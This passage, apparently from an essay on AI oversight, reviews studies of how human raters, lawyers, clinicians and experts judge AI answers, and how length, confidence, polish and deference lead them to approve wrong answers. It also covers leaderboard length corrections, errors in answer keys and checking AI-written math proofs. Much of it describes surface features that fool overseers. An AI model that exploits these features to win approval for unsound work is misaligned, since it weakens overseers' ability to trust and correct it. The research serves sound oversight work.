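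Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits what one already believes. That is probably the best explanation, but GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the web pages about those 12 may have been unusually misleading. If so, they would have misled an unbiased searcher too, and similar information may have misled GPT-4. Having a larger group of people research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer could help tell the two explanations apart.

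The last step is deciding whether to commit to an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and people's confidence rises above it. With 10 cents to gain or lose, people should answer if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Participants who had both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100, so most of them probably expected to gain by answering.

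The two explanations have different remedies. If raters commit too readily, an easy way to say "unsure" and a larger penalty for mistakes should help. If they sincerely believe the wrong answer, they won't use the "unsure" button, and they will think they are unlikely to face even a large penalty. Marcoccia and colleagues don't determine whether the cause is trust, a feeling that there is less to lose by answering, or fluency. The confidence ratings make it seem unlikely that raters agree with the AI out of carelessness alone.

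### Why deference can suit a user and fail an overseer

Someone who just wants the right answer can do best by deferring to the AI. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants scored 71% after questioning the chatbot at length, but would have scored 75% by copying its answers. The case for copying gets stronger as models improve.

An overseer, by contrast, has to provide information about whether the AI is right. Their verdicts do this only if they approve right answers more often than wrong ones. An overseer who always defers to the AI is no more useful than the accept-all rater in the 100-answer example.

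By this standard, the participants who scored 71% were more useful than someone who always copied the chatbot. If one treats their final choices as verdicts on the chatbot's direct answers, about 80% of the answers they approved were right, compared with 59% of those they rejected. A copier would have approved every answer and scored 75%, four points higher than the participants, but the participants' choices gave a weak indication of where the errors were.

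Accuracy is a poor basis for paying raters. In the later part of the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and participants did about as well as before. A rater who copied GPT-4 on every question would earn an average bonus of $11.25 per question. One who looked for errors and sometimes rejected a right answer could easily earn less.

A developer could instead score raters by averaging their accuracy on right AI answers and their accuracy on wrong ones. A rater who always copies the AI would then score 50%, and the participants in the first experiment would score about 60%. The developer would need to mix in some answers whose gold labels are already known, without letting raters tell which ones they are. This scoring would reward raters for trying to find errors, but they would still need the knowledge to find them.

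Hiding the AI's answer until the rater has researched the question would deal with more of the problem, but the rater would lose the search terms and reasoning that the answer provides. It also works only if the rater can't guess the answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person judging whether a powerful model's claim to share human goals is truthful. That person knows the claim before the evaluation starts and may already be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things.

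## Length, confidence and polish as substitutes for correctness

Raters who can't tell whether an answer is right can still see how long it is, how confident it sounds and how neatly it is laid out. If they must choose between two answers, they can always use these features to decide.

Relying on length, confidence or polish can be reasonable. Suppose that in pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the right one is longer 60% of the time. A rater who knows nothing about the subject would score 50% by guessing and 60% by always choosing the longer answer. But the developer who pays for these choices learns only which answer has more words, which a program could count for almost nothing. The rule also stops working if a new model writes long answers whether or not they are correct, and raters who can't assess the content may not notice.

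Raters have a length bias if they prefer the longer of two equally good answers. Votes on ordinary answers don't show how strong this bias is, because longer answers usually differ in content too, so researchers try to change one feature while keeping correctness fixed. In the NMR example, they could write a short and a long version of both the eight-signal and the ten-signal answer. If raters chose the right answer 65% of the time when it was longer and 50% when it was shorter, length would explain the difference, as long as the long versions contained no better chemistry.

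### Lawyers comparing legal work

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or explaining to a client what a merger agreement forbids before closing. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and could skip tasks outside their field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers, under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and clear reasoning.

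In 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer that the model had been instructed to make better. Guessing would give 50%. The correct choice was defined by the model's instructions, so the figure doesn't measure how well lawyers detect legal errors. Some answers written under the "good" instruction may have been better than the "excellent" answers they were compared with.

The answer meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a typical task, the excellent answer was about twice as long as the intermediate one. The lawyers chose the shorter answer about a third of the time, so they can't have been choosing by length alone. But their success could have come from recognising quality, favouring length, or both.

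Yang and colleagues then brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one, again instructing it to produce lower quality. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, the new version was meant to have about 2,100. The table shows how often the lawyers chose the excellent answer.

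| Excellent answer compared with | Comparisons | When it was longer | When it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both together | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Both times, the longer answer won more often than not. The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 41.

Yang and colleagues then estimated how much of the original preference was due to length. They assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, so L is 13.3 points and Q is 7.0. Length would then account for about 66% of the lawyers' 20.3-point advantage over guessing, and with equal lengths they would have chosen the excellent answer 57% of the time. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate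 is rough, and everything else could account for anywhere from 6% to 57% of the advantage.

Yang and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't fully separate length from substance. A model that has to write 2,100 words instead of 900 may add useful analysis, in which case some of the lawyers who switched to the longer answer had a good reason, and 66% overstates the bias. But if the model filled the space with repetition, the longer answer was worse, and the figure is too low. To find out which happened, someone would have to judge independently whether the new answers were legally better.

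In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the longer, supposedly better answer about as often when the length gap was small as when it was large. They chose it 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 words or more). If they were giving credit for each additional point, a gap of 2,000 words should have mattered more than a gap of 200. They may have noticed which answer was longer and taken that as a sign of thoroughness, though the same pattern could arise if very long answers were tiresome enough to cancel out their extra merit.

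The lawyers probably didn't read everything. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, although they could have spent up to 20. Each task involved three comparisons among the same three answers. Judging from the gaps and ratios in length, those answers probably totaled more than 4,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take over 16 minutes, but three comparisons at the median time would take less than six. These raters had the training to assess the content, so to the extent that relying on length was a mistake, it may reflect how they spent their time rather than what they knew.

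The lawyers also scored answers to other tasks with rubrics that legal experts had written. Those scores put the answers in the intended order only 54.2% of the time and took a median of 4.7 minutes each. The intended order was almost identical to the order of length, so a method more sensitive to length would have scored higher in this study even if it measured quality no better. The result therefore doesn't show that an overall comparison captures legal quality better than a rubric does.

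### Longer versions of the same answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to changing length alone. They had GPT-4o answer 100 ordinary questions that users had asked chatbots. GPT-4o then lengthened each answer, having been told to change nothing else, and shortened the result to make a second version. Each pair consisted of these two versions. Because both were rewrites, any oddities from rewriting were less likely to favour one of them.

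The study also had people judge the pairs. For each pair, three crowdworkers from Prolific chose the better answer or declared a tie, and the majority decided. People leaned toward the shorter version, preferring the longer one in only 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority (33.7%). Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average.

The raters' preference was not very firm, since the reported agreement rate implies that all three agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs. But even allowing for a margin of about ten points either way, 33.7% is hard to reconcile with a general human preference for longer answers.

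The crowdworkers saw a short answer to an everyday question beside a wordier version of the same answer, so they could easily see that the extra words added nothing. The lawyers saw long documents that the model had written separately, and they would have had to work to find out whether the extra pages contained anything valuable. People may well reward length when they haven't examined what it adds, but dislike it when they recognise it as padding. If so, length bias should be strongest where checking takes the most work, which is also where developers most need raters to check. Comparing these two studies doesn't test this directly, because they also differ in their raters, subject and method of lengthening.

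In the same experiments, crowdworkers' preferences varied with the kind of polish. They preferred answers with more structure, such as lists, in nearly nine pairs out of ten, about as often as the reward models did. They preferred the version with more technical jargon only 20.9% of the time. They chose the version that agreed more with the user about half the time, whereas commercial language models used as judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

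Both versions in a pair were meant to make the same claims, so these results don't show how raters judge a polished answer that is wrong. Choosing the more readable of two equally correct answers is sensible. To test whether raters mistake polish for correctness, the researchers would have to pair a polished wrong answer with a plain correct one, on a subject the raters don't know.

The experiment does show why ordinary votes can mislead. Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train reward models, with preference labels that they treat as human. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. This suggests that raters slightly like jargon, but in the controlled pairs they clearly disliked it. In ordinary answers, technical terms tend to come with technical detail, and raters may have wanted the detail. Reward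 models trained on such votes can learn to give higher scores for the terms themselves.

### What clinicians reward

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of votes, also from people with relevant training. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 blinded comparisons between answers by 13 models to clinical questions. They also rated answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. Winning answers were longer than losing ones, but nobody deliberately varied the length, so this is a correlation, like the 54.4% for jargon.

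Elhassan and colleagues examined what drove clinicians' choices between two answers in 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings. They predicted each choice from the differences between the answers, and measured the fit on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, while predictions from length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, scored 0.588. They conclude that surface features explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does.

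That conclusion depends on counting completeness as a surface feature. Clinicians rated completeness, and an incomplete answer that leaves out a warning sign of meningitis could kill someone. The two groups of features also overlap in most of what they explain. A model with all the features reached 0.731, so adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness improved the fit by only about 0.18, and adding accuracy and harmlessness to the surface features improved it by about 0.14. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of length by itself.

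The clinicians' choices also rarely contradicted their own ratings. They rated the chosen answer as less accurate than the rejected one in 2.1% of comparisons, and as more harmful in 4.0%. The title's claim rests more on the 39% of comparisons in which the chosen answer had no advantage in accuracy, almost always because the clinician had rated both answers the same. If two answers are equally accurate, a clinician might as well choose the clearer one. When the accuracy ratings differed, the clinician chose the answer rated more accurate about 97% of the time.

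This is reassuring only if the ratings are right. The same clinician rated the answers and chose between them, so a missed error or an undeserved good impression would affect both the ratings and the choice. A fluent, thorough-looking answer could get a higher accuracy rating and then win the vote, and the ratings and votes would be perfectly consistent. Elhassan and colleagues do show that a vote leaves out information that the ratings contain. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell whether an answer won because it was more accurate or because it was clearer than an equally accurate, or equally dangerous, alternative.

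Clinicians gave a failing accuracy rating to about half of the longer answers in the dataset and a quarter of the shorter ones. Some of this difference must come from the questions, because long case descriptions also had higher failure rates than short ones. Still, across the dataset as a whole, a clinician would have had little reason to take length as a sign of accuracy.

### Sounding sure

Confidence is a more dangerous cue than length, because it bears directly on whether to believe an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to mark errors and give an overall score. An answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived in it, so asking raters to look specifically for errors didn't remove the influence of tone.

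In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. This result isolates the effect of length better than the lawyers' preference does, because the study measured belief in the answer rather than overall liking. A reader may reasonably like a longer explanation, but it should raise their confidence only if it gives them better evidence.

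Steyvers and colleagues also changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, measured from its internal probabilities. People's estimates then became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the problem is that the tone stays the same whether or not the model is likely to be right, rather than that people listen to it.

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and it sounds sure in 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A rater should then be 82% confident in an answer that sounds sure and 43% confident in one that sounds hesitant. Now suppose the model sounds sure in 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Its tone carries no information about correctness, so the rater should stay at 75%. A rater used to the first model will still go up to 82% when an answer sounds sure, including for 95% of the wrong ones.

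### Choices that raters don't recognise

If raters often choose for slight or superficial reasons, their choices may not be very firm. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from psychology. In the original experiments, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

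Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose the better of two chatbot answers, 20 times each. The pairs came from Anthropic's public RLHF dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of these pages per person showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

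One participant had chosen an answer explaining that people associated Lucifer with the planet Venus, the bright "morning star". The swapped answer claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

That case isn't typical. The reason clearly drew on the answer the participant had rejected in only 21% of the swaps. In 34.5%, it still matched the answer they had chosen, so they seem to have remembered their choice and either overlooked the swap or not bothered to mention it. Another 35.5% of the reasons were too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, with a manual check. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people didn't know what they had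 chosen.

The experiment suggests that many preferences are weak enough for a rater to accept the opposite one. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because real rating platforms don't swap the answers and they record the choice the rater made. Many platforms also keep both answers on the screen, and most don't ask for a reason. A direct test would give people the same pairs again a week later and count how often they changed their minds, which Wu lists as future work.

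A simpler figure from the same experiment may be more informative about ratings. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. If every pair has a better answer, and the participants and the original raters pick it equally often and make unrelated mistakes, then each group picks it about 67% of the time. But many pairs may have no better answer, and raters would then have to choose by taste or by some small visible difference.

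Choice blindness also makes the reasons raters write less reliable. Developers sometimes ask raters to justify their choices, hoping to keep them honest and learn what they value. But some of Wu's participants gave fluent reasons for choices they hadn't made. Wu cites an older experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position. A rater who favours long answers may just as sincerely write that the longer answer was more accurate, so experiments on length have to vary it rather than ask raters about it.

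Language models used as judges can similarly be swayed by false claims about their choices or by pressure to reconsider. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the other answer. Nine almost always corrected this, but they could look back at the reasons they had just given. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements when its first reply contained only a choice, up from 1.5% when it also contained reasons. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Several of these models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

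### Correcting a leaderboard for length

Public leaderboards can't run a controlled experiment on every vote, so they correct for style with statistics. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers by two anonymous models, introduced such a correction in 2024 for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section. With length as the only style feature, the formula is

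P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ·ΔL)

Here σ is the same logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and θ is a model's quality. ΔL is how much longer A's answer is than B's, in standard deviations, and γ is the weight voters give to length. The leaderboard estimates the θs and γ together from all the votes, then ranks the models by θ alone.

If two models are equally good, γ is 0.25 and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A wins σ(0.25) = 56% of the votes. This advantage matters more when one model's answers are nearly always longer. On the scale many leaderboards use, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, a γ·ΔL of 0.25 equals 43 points, which can easily be more than the gap between two top models.

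The method can separate length from quality because the difference in length between two models' answers varies. Suppose A beats B 65% of the time when its answer is one standard deviation longer, and 53% of the time when it is one standard deviation shorter. The log-odds of these win rates are 0.62 and 0.12. Half their sum, 0.37, is the difference in quality, and half the gap between them, 0.25, is the length effect γ. With answers of equal length, A would win 59% of the votes. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the two effects could not be separated using only votes between A and B, and the leaderboard would need a γ estimated from other models.

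The same calculation applied to the lawyers' 70.3% and 43.7% gives a quality difference of 0.30 and a length effect of 0.56, so the longer of two equally good answers would win about 64% of the time. This length effect is larger than in the leaderboard example, though the raters, the answers and the typical gaps in length all differ.

The formula also assumes that each additional standard deviation of length adds the same amount to the log-odds of winning. With a γ of 0.25, the longer of two equally good answers should win 56% of the votes at a gap of one standard deviation, 62% at two and 68% at three. The lawyers' choices showed no such steady increase. If voters mostly notice which answer is longer, rather than by how much, the correction will be too weak for small gaps and too strong for large ones.

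### When the longer answer deserves to win

The main objection to this is that longer answers are often better. A legal memo needs more space to deal with exceptions, as does a medical answer to list the symptoms that require an ambulance. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own results, writing that quality in law often consists of edge cases and attention to detail, which add length.

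A statistical correction can't separate this kind of length from padding. Suppose model A adds a useful warning about drug interactions to its medical answers, which makes them 100 words longer, and voters prefer them because of the warning. A will then win more often when its answers are longer, and the leaderboard will attribute at least some of that advantage to γ instead of A's quality score. A model that leaves out the warning will move up relative to A, although its answers are worse.

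The crowdworkers' dislike of padding suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. If γ were positive only because people like extra words, they should also have preferred the lengthened versions that Bharadwaj and colleagues showed them, and they mostly didn't. On a leaderboard, γ may therefore at least partly measure a preference for the content that longer answers usually contain. The evidence is thin. It comes from 89 pairs on everyday questions, and raters may have disliked the stilted prose of the longer versions more than their length.

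A leaderboard could estimate length bias more fairly by including some pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other. The preference for the padded copy would show how much voters reward words that add nothing, and the leaderboard could subtract only that much. Padded copies are easy to produce for everyday questions, but for specialist questions an expert would have to confirm that the extra words add nothing, and user votes were supposed to avoid the need for expert review.

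The formula corrects only for features that someone has measured, and an assertive tone is much harder to measure than the number of words or headings. If voters prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones of the same length, the confident model will still get a higher quality score (θ) after the correction.

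## When the rater is an expert

When raters don't know enough to judge an answer, a developer can hire experts instead. The experts' scores on GPQA suggest this should help a lot, but those experts answered short questions with four options. A specialist who rates an AI's research report may have hundreds of claims to check, with no indication of which ones are wrong.

### Specialists checking reports in their own field

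In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists on AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students in subjects such as control theory, public health and education, each with at least one first-author publication in the area they would check. Each student wrote six research questions from their own specialty. AI research tools, including OpenAI's and Google's, then searched the literature and wrote reports on these questions. Each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

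For each report, the student marked about 40 sentences as supported by the scientific literature, contradicted by it, or inconclusive. Huang and colleagues already knew the right verdict on 143 of the 621 sentences in the test set. For 120 of these, they had taken a real sentence from a report and inserted an error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a conclusion that went further than the evidence. This took little expertise, because they only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. The other 23 were true, narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that a language model and then a person had checked against the cited source.

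Without assistance, the students got 87 of the 143 known claims right (60.8%). Most of the known claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, if "contradicted" and "inconclusive" both count as rejecting a claim.

The 60.8% accuracy covers both true and false claims, but it can be used to bound the false positive rate. If all 56 of the students' mistakes were false claims they accepted, the rate was 47%. If 23 of the mistakes were instead rejections of the 23 true claims, it was 28%. So even in their own specialties, on reports they had picked themselves, the students missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

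With fifteen reports at three per student, only about five students took part, and a different five students might have done noticeably better or worse. The planted errors may also have been harder to spot than the ones AI tools make on their own, although Huang and colleagues modelled them on failures they had seen in real reports.

The students had no stated time limit per claim. The whole project took over 400 expert-hours, and the first pass accounted for 65.5% of the expert time spent on the test set. Even if all 400 hours had gone to the test set, the first pass would have averaged about 25 minutes per claim. Students earned about $30 an hour on average and received full pay only if they did well enough on claims with known answers hidden among the others, so they had a reason to try.

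About a month later, Huang and colleagues showed the students how they had made the known claims, and the students agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts. The students could evidently understand the errors once somebody pointed them out, so they more likely missed them through lack of time or attention than through ignorance. Errors are easier to see in hindsight, though.

### Auditing the disputed labels

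The same students then did three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent checked the claims and explained its verdicts. Where the agent disagreed with the current label, the student compared the two explanations and either kept the label or changed it. Students didn't know how good the agents were, but they were warned in their instructions that both the agents and their own earlier verdicts contained mistakes. Later rounds used stronger agents.

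| Round | AI agent | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the first pass and raised accuracy by 30 percentage points. By the end, the labels were wrong on 13 of the 143 known claims.

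Huang and colleagues also report how the students responded to an agent, in percentages that match the first audit. The agent was right on 104 of the 143 claims. The students had been wrong on 40 of those and switched to the right verdict on 32. On another 23 claims, the students had been right and the agent was wrong, and the students kept their verdict on 19. With the agent, the students were right on 80.4% of the claims, compared with 60.8% on their own and 73% for the agent alone.

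On the remaining 16 claims, the student and the agent were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. An audit that starts from disagreements can't find mistakes that the expert and the AI share. Later agents revealed some of these mistakes by being right where the first agent was wrong, but this won't work for mistakes that every available model makes.

It's also hard to say how much of the gain came from the agents' explanations. The students were looking at disputed claims for a second, third or fourth time, and they knew from the disagreement where to look. A comparison group that re-examined the same claims without an AI's explanation would help separate these effects.

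### Scientists judging reviews of papers

Peer review is the best-established way to have experts check new work. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms in their own subfields. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether the correct ones mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that mattered at least a little.

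GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

The format of the reviews probably favoured the AI. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to raise at most five points, and the AI's points came with supporting quotations. The human reviews contained nearly nine points on average and had been written for a journal, without that format. A reviewer who lists every small flaw will have a lower average rating than one who reports only the five most serious, even if both understand the paper equally well.

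The overlap between reviewers may be more informative about experts. A second human reviewer of the same paper raised only 25.8% of the points the first one had. If reviewers worked independently and all problems were equally easy to find, this would mean each reviewer finds about 26% of the problems and three together find about 59%. Real reviewers may find fewer, because obvious problems inflate the overlap, or more, because they don't write down everything they notice. Either way, the lack of an objection from an expert is weak evidence that a point is sound.

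Experts' overall verdicts vary too. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees still agreed more than they would have by chance. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, it would have rejected three-quarters of those the other accepted.

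Raters can have a high agreement rate despite this much disagreement when most items get the same verdict. Suppose two scientists judge the same 1,000 criticisms, most of which are sound.

| | Second scientist accepts | Second scientist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First scientist accepts | 807 | 75 |
| First scientist rejects | 75 | 43 |

The two scientists agree on 85% of the criticisms, but each accepts about 88%, so they would agree on 79% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.28. When one scientist rejects a criticism, the other rejects it only 36% of the time, and this figure matters more than the 85% to a developer who hires experts to find errors.

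### Errors in experts' answer keys

Experts also write the answer keys that researchers use to score models and raters. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and other mathematicians reviewed each one (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20.

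That estimate was far too low for the finished benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

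The 5% and the 42% aren't directly comparable, because Epoch added problems after the first estimate and the 42% may include badly worded questions as well as wrong answers. But these differences would have to be very large to explain an eightfold increase, so the second reviewers probably missed many errors too. Errors in an answer key lower the scores of the strongest models most, because those models are the most likely to answer correctly where the key is wrong.

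Science benchmarks have similar problems. Huang and colleagues' fact-checking agent disagreed with SciFact, a benchmark that tests claims against the abstracts of research papers, on 29 of 188 claims. They found that in 12 of those cases the abstract didn't support SciFact's verdict. For example, SciFact says it is true that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but women with one rare mutation had about twice the odds of the disease, a result just short of statistical significance.

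ExpertQA is closer to ordinary rating work, because its labels are experts' judgments of sentences in AI answers. The agent disagreed with 90 of 200 labels that the original annotators had marked as definite. Fourteen of those 90 sentences made no checkable factual claim. Experts rejudged 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the agent on 28.

These 28 cases don't give an error rate for all of ExpertQA, because Huang and colleagues sampled equal numbers of "definitely correct" and "definitely incorrect" labels. The new experts could also use AI tools, which may have led them to the same conclusions as the agent. Still, 28 out of 30 is a poor result for labels that the original experts had given with full confidence.

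### How much better specialists do

Specialists far outperform other raters on some tasks. On GPQA, experts beat skilled outsiders by 31 percentage points. In Cecil and Freedman's medical study, experts also caught many errors that the first-pass raters had missed, but some of those raters had medical training too, so the study doesn't cleanly compare experts with laypeople.

Specialists may also be harder to mislead. In the first DeepFact audit, when the agent was wrong, the students ended up with the right verdict 49% of the time. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people without specialist knowledge did so in 37.5% of the cases where the chatbot was wrong. But the tasks were very different. The DeepFact students had researched the claim and committed to a verdict before they saw the AI's, which would probably help a layperson resist bad advice too.

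None of these studies had specialists and laypeople judge the same AI answers with the same amount of time, so the size of the experts' advantage remains uncertain. It should be largest when an error contradicts something the experts already know, and smaller when they, like laypeople, have to look the answer up.

### Narrow specialties and limited time

Expert raters often don't know everything an answer covers. In a pilot for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues asked people with PhD-level training to check reports slightly outside their specialty. A researcher in reinforcement learning for language models, for instance, might get a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Both topics belong to the same branch of AI, but raters often took longer and made more errors outside their specialty. Professors had broader knowledge but were often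 less familiar with the details than current PhD students. Huang and colleagues published these observations without error rates.

Even the best experts have this problem. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some FrontierMath problems. Besiroglu and colleagues report that he said they were "all not really in my area" and that he had no idea how to solve them. A company that hires "a mathematician" to rate proofs may well get someone in his position.

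Adding a second expert doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. In the DeepFact pilot, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement but not accuracy.

Experts also run out of time. Huang and colleagues found that one hard claim could take hours to check and a report could contain hundreds of claims. At half an hour each, 300 claims would take 150 hours and cost $4,500 at $30 an hour. They therefore had the students check only about 40 claims per report, favouring the most important ones and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Even so, annotators in the pilot became less careful as sessions went on. Experts may also use less time than they have, like the lawyers who compared long documents in about two minutes.

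### Results that are new to everyone

More time and a closer match between the expert's specialty and the question would help experts judge answers to solved problems, but some AI answers are proposed solutions to problems nobody has solved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

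Some of the results come with a machine-checkable proof in the formal language Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says about 42% of the main results do, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. The two figures are probably compatible. If each of the 372 families has one main result, then about 156 main results have Lean proofs, which is close to 162. Many of the other manuscripts contain consequences or alternative proofs.

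Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to check the formal statement and decide whether the result is new and worth having. This requires expertise, but usually far less reading than a long proof does.

For the other results, somebody has to read the proof. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation.

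Together, the withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors could be much higher, because nobody has counted how many of the 722 manuscripts specialists have read closely. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals. The number could be low because the proofs are mostly sound or because few people have worked through them.

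Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area of number theory. He found only seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified.

Poor writing makes a proof harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. An unreadable proof may still be correct, but the reader has to reconstruct the argument before looking for mistakes.

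First Proof, a smaller project that tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, gives an idea of how much refereeing this would take. In its first round, in February 2026, some solutions that initially looked credible soon came into doubt, and Scientific American reported that proper vetting would take experts days. The second round had ten problems, and the organisers had two or three referees review each one, according to Harvard FAS. At that rate, the roughly 216 result families without a Lean proof would need between 430 and 650 referee reports.

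Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help reviewers judge how sceptical to be. If the model solved 400 of the 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest, 36 of the results released would be false, or about 8% of them. A referee reading one of these proofs has no answer key, and perhaps no colleague who knows the problem better.

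Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have kept the verified proofs from making the others seem more credible, though the others would have been just as hard to check.

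## What happens when models are trained on these ratings

When a developer trains a model on human ratings, a mistake that raters make regularly can affect all of the model's later answers, because RLHF trains the model to give more of the kinds of answers that raters like.

### A rater who rewards only polish

In RLHF, developers usually don't let the model chase the highest score at any cost. They also penalise it for departing from the version they started with, since otherwise it might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Training then aims to maximise

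average reward − β × average of ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

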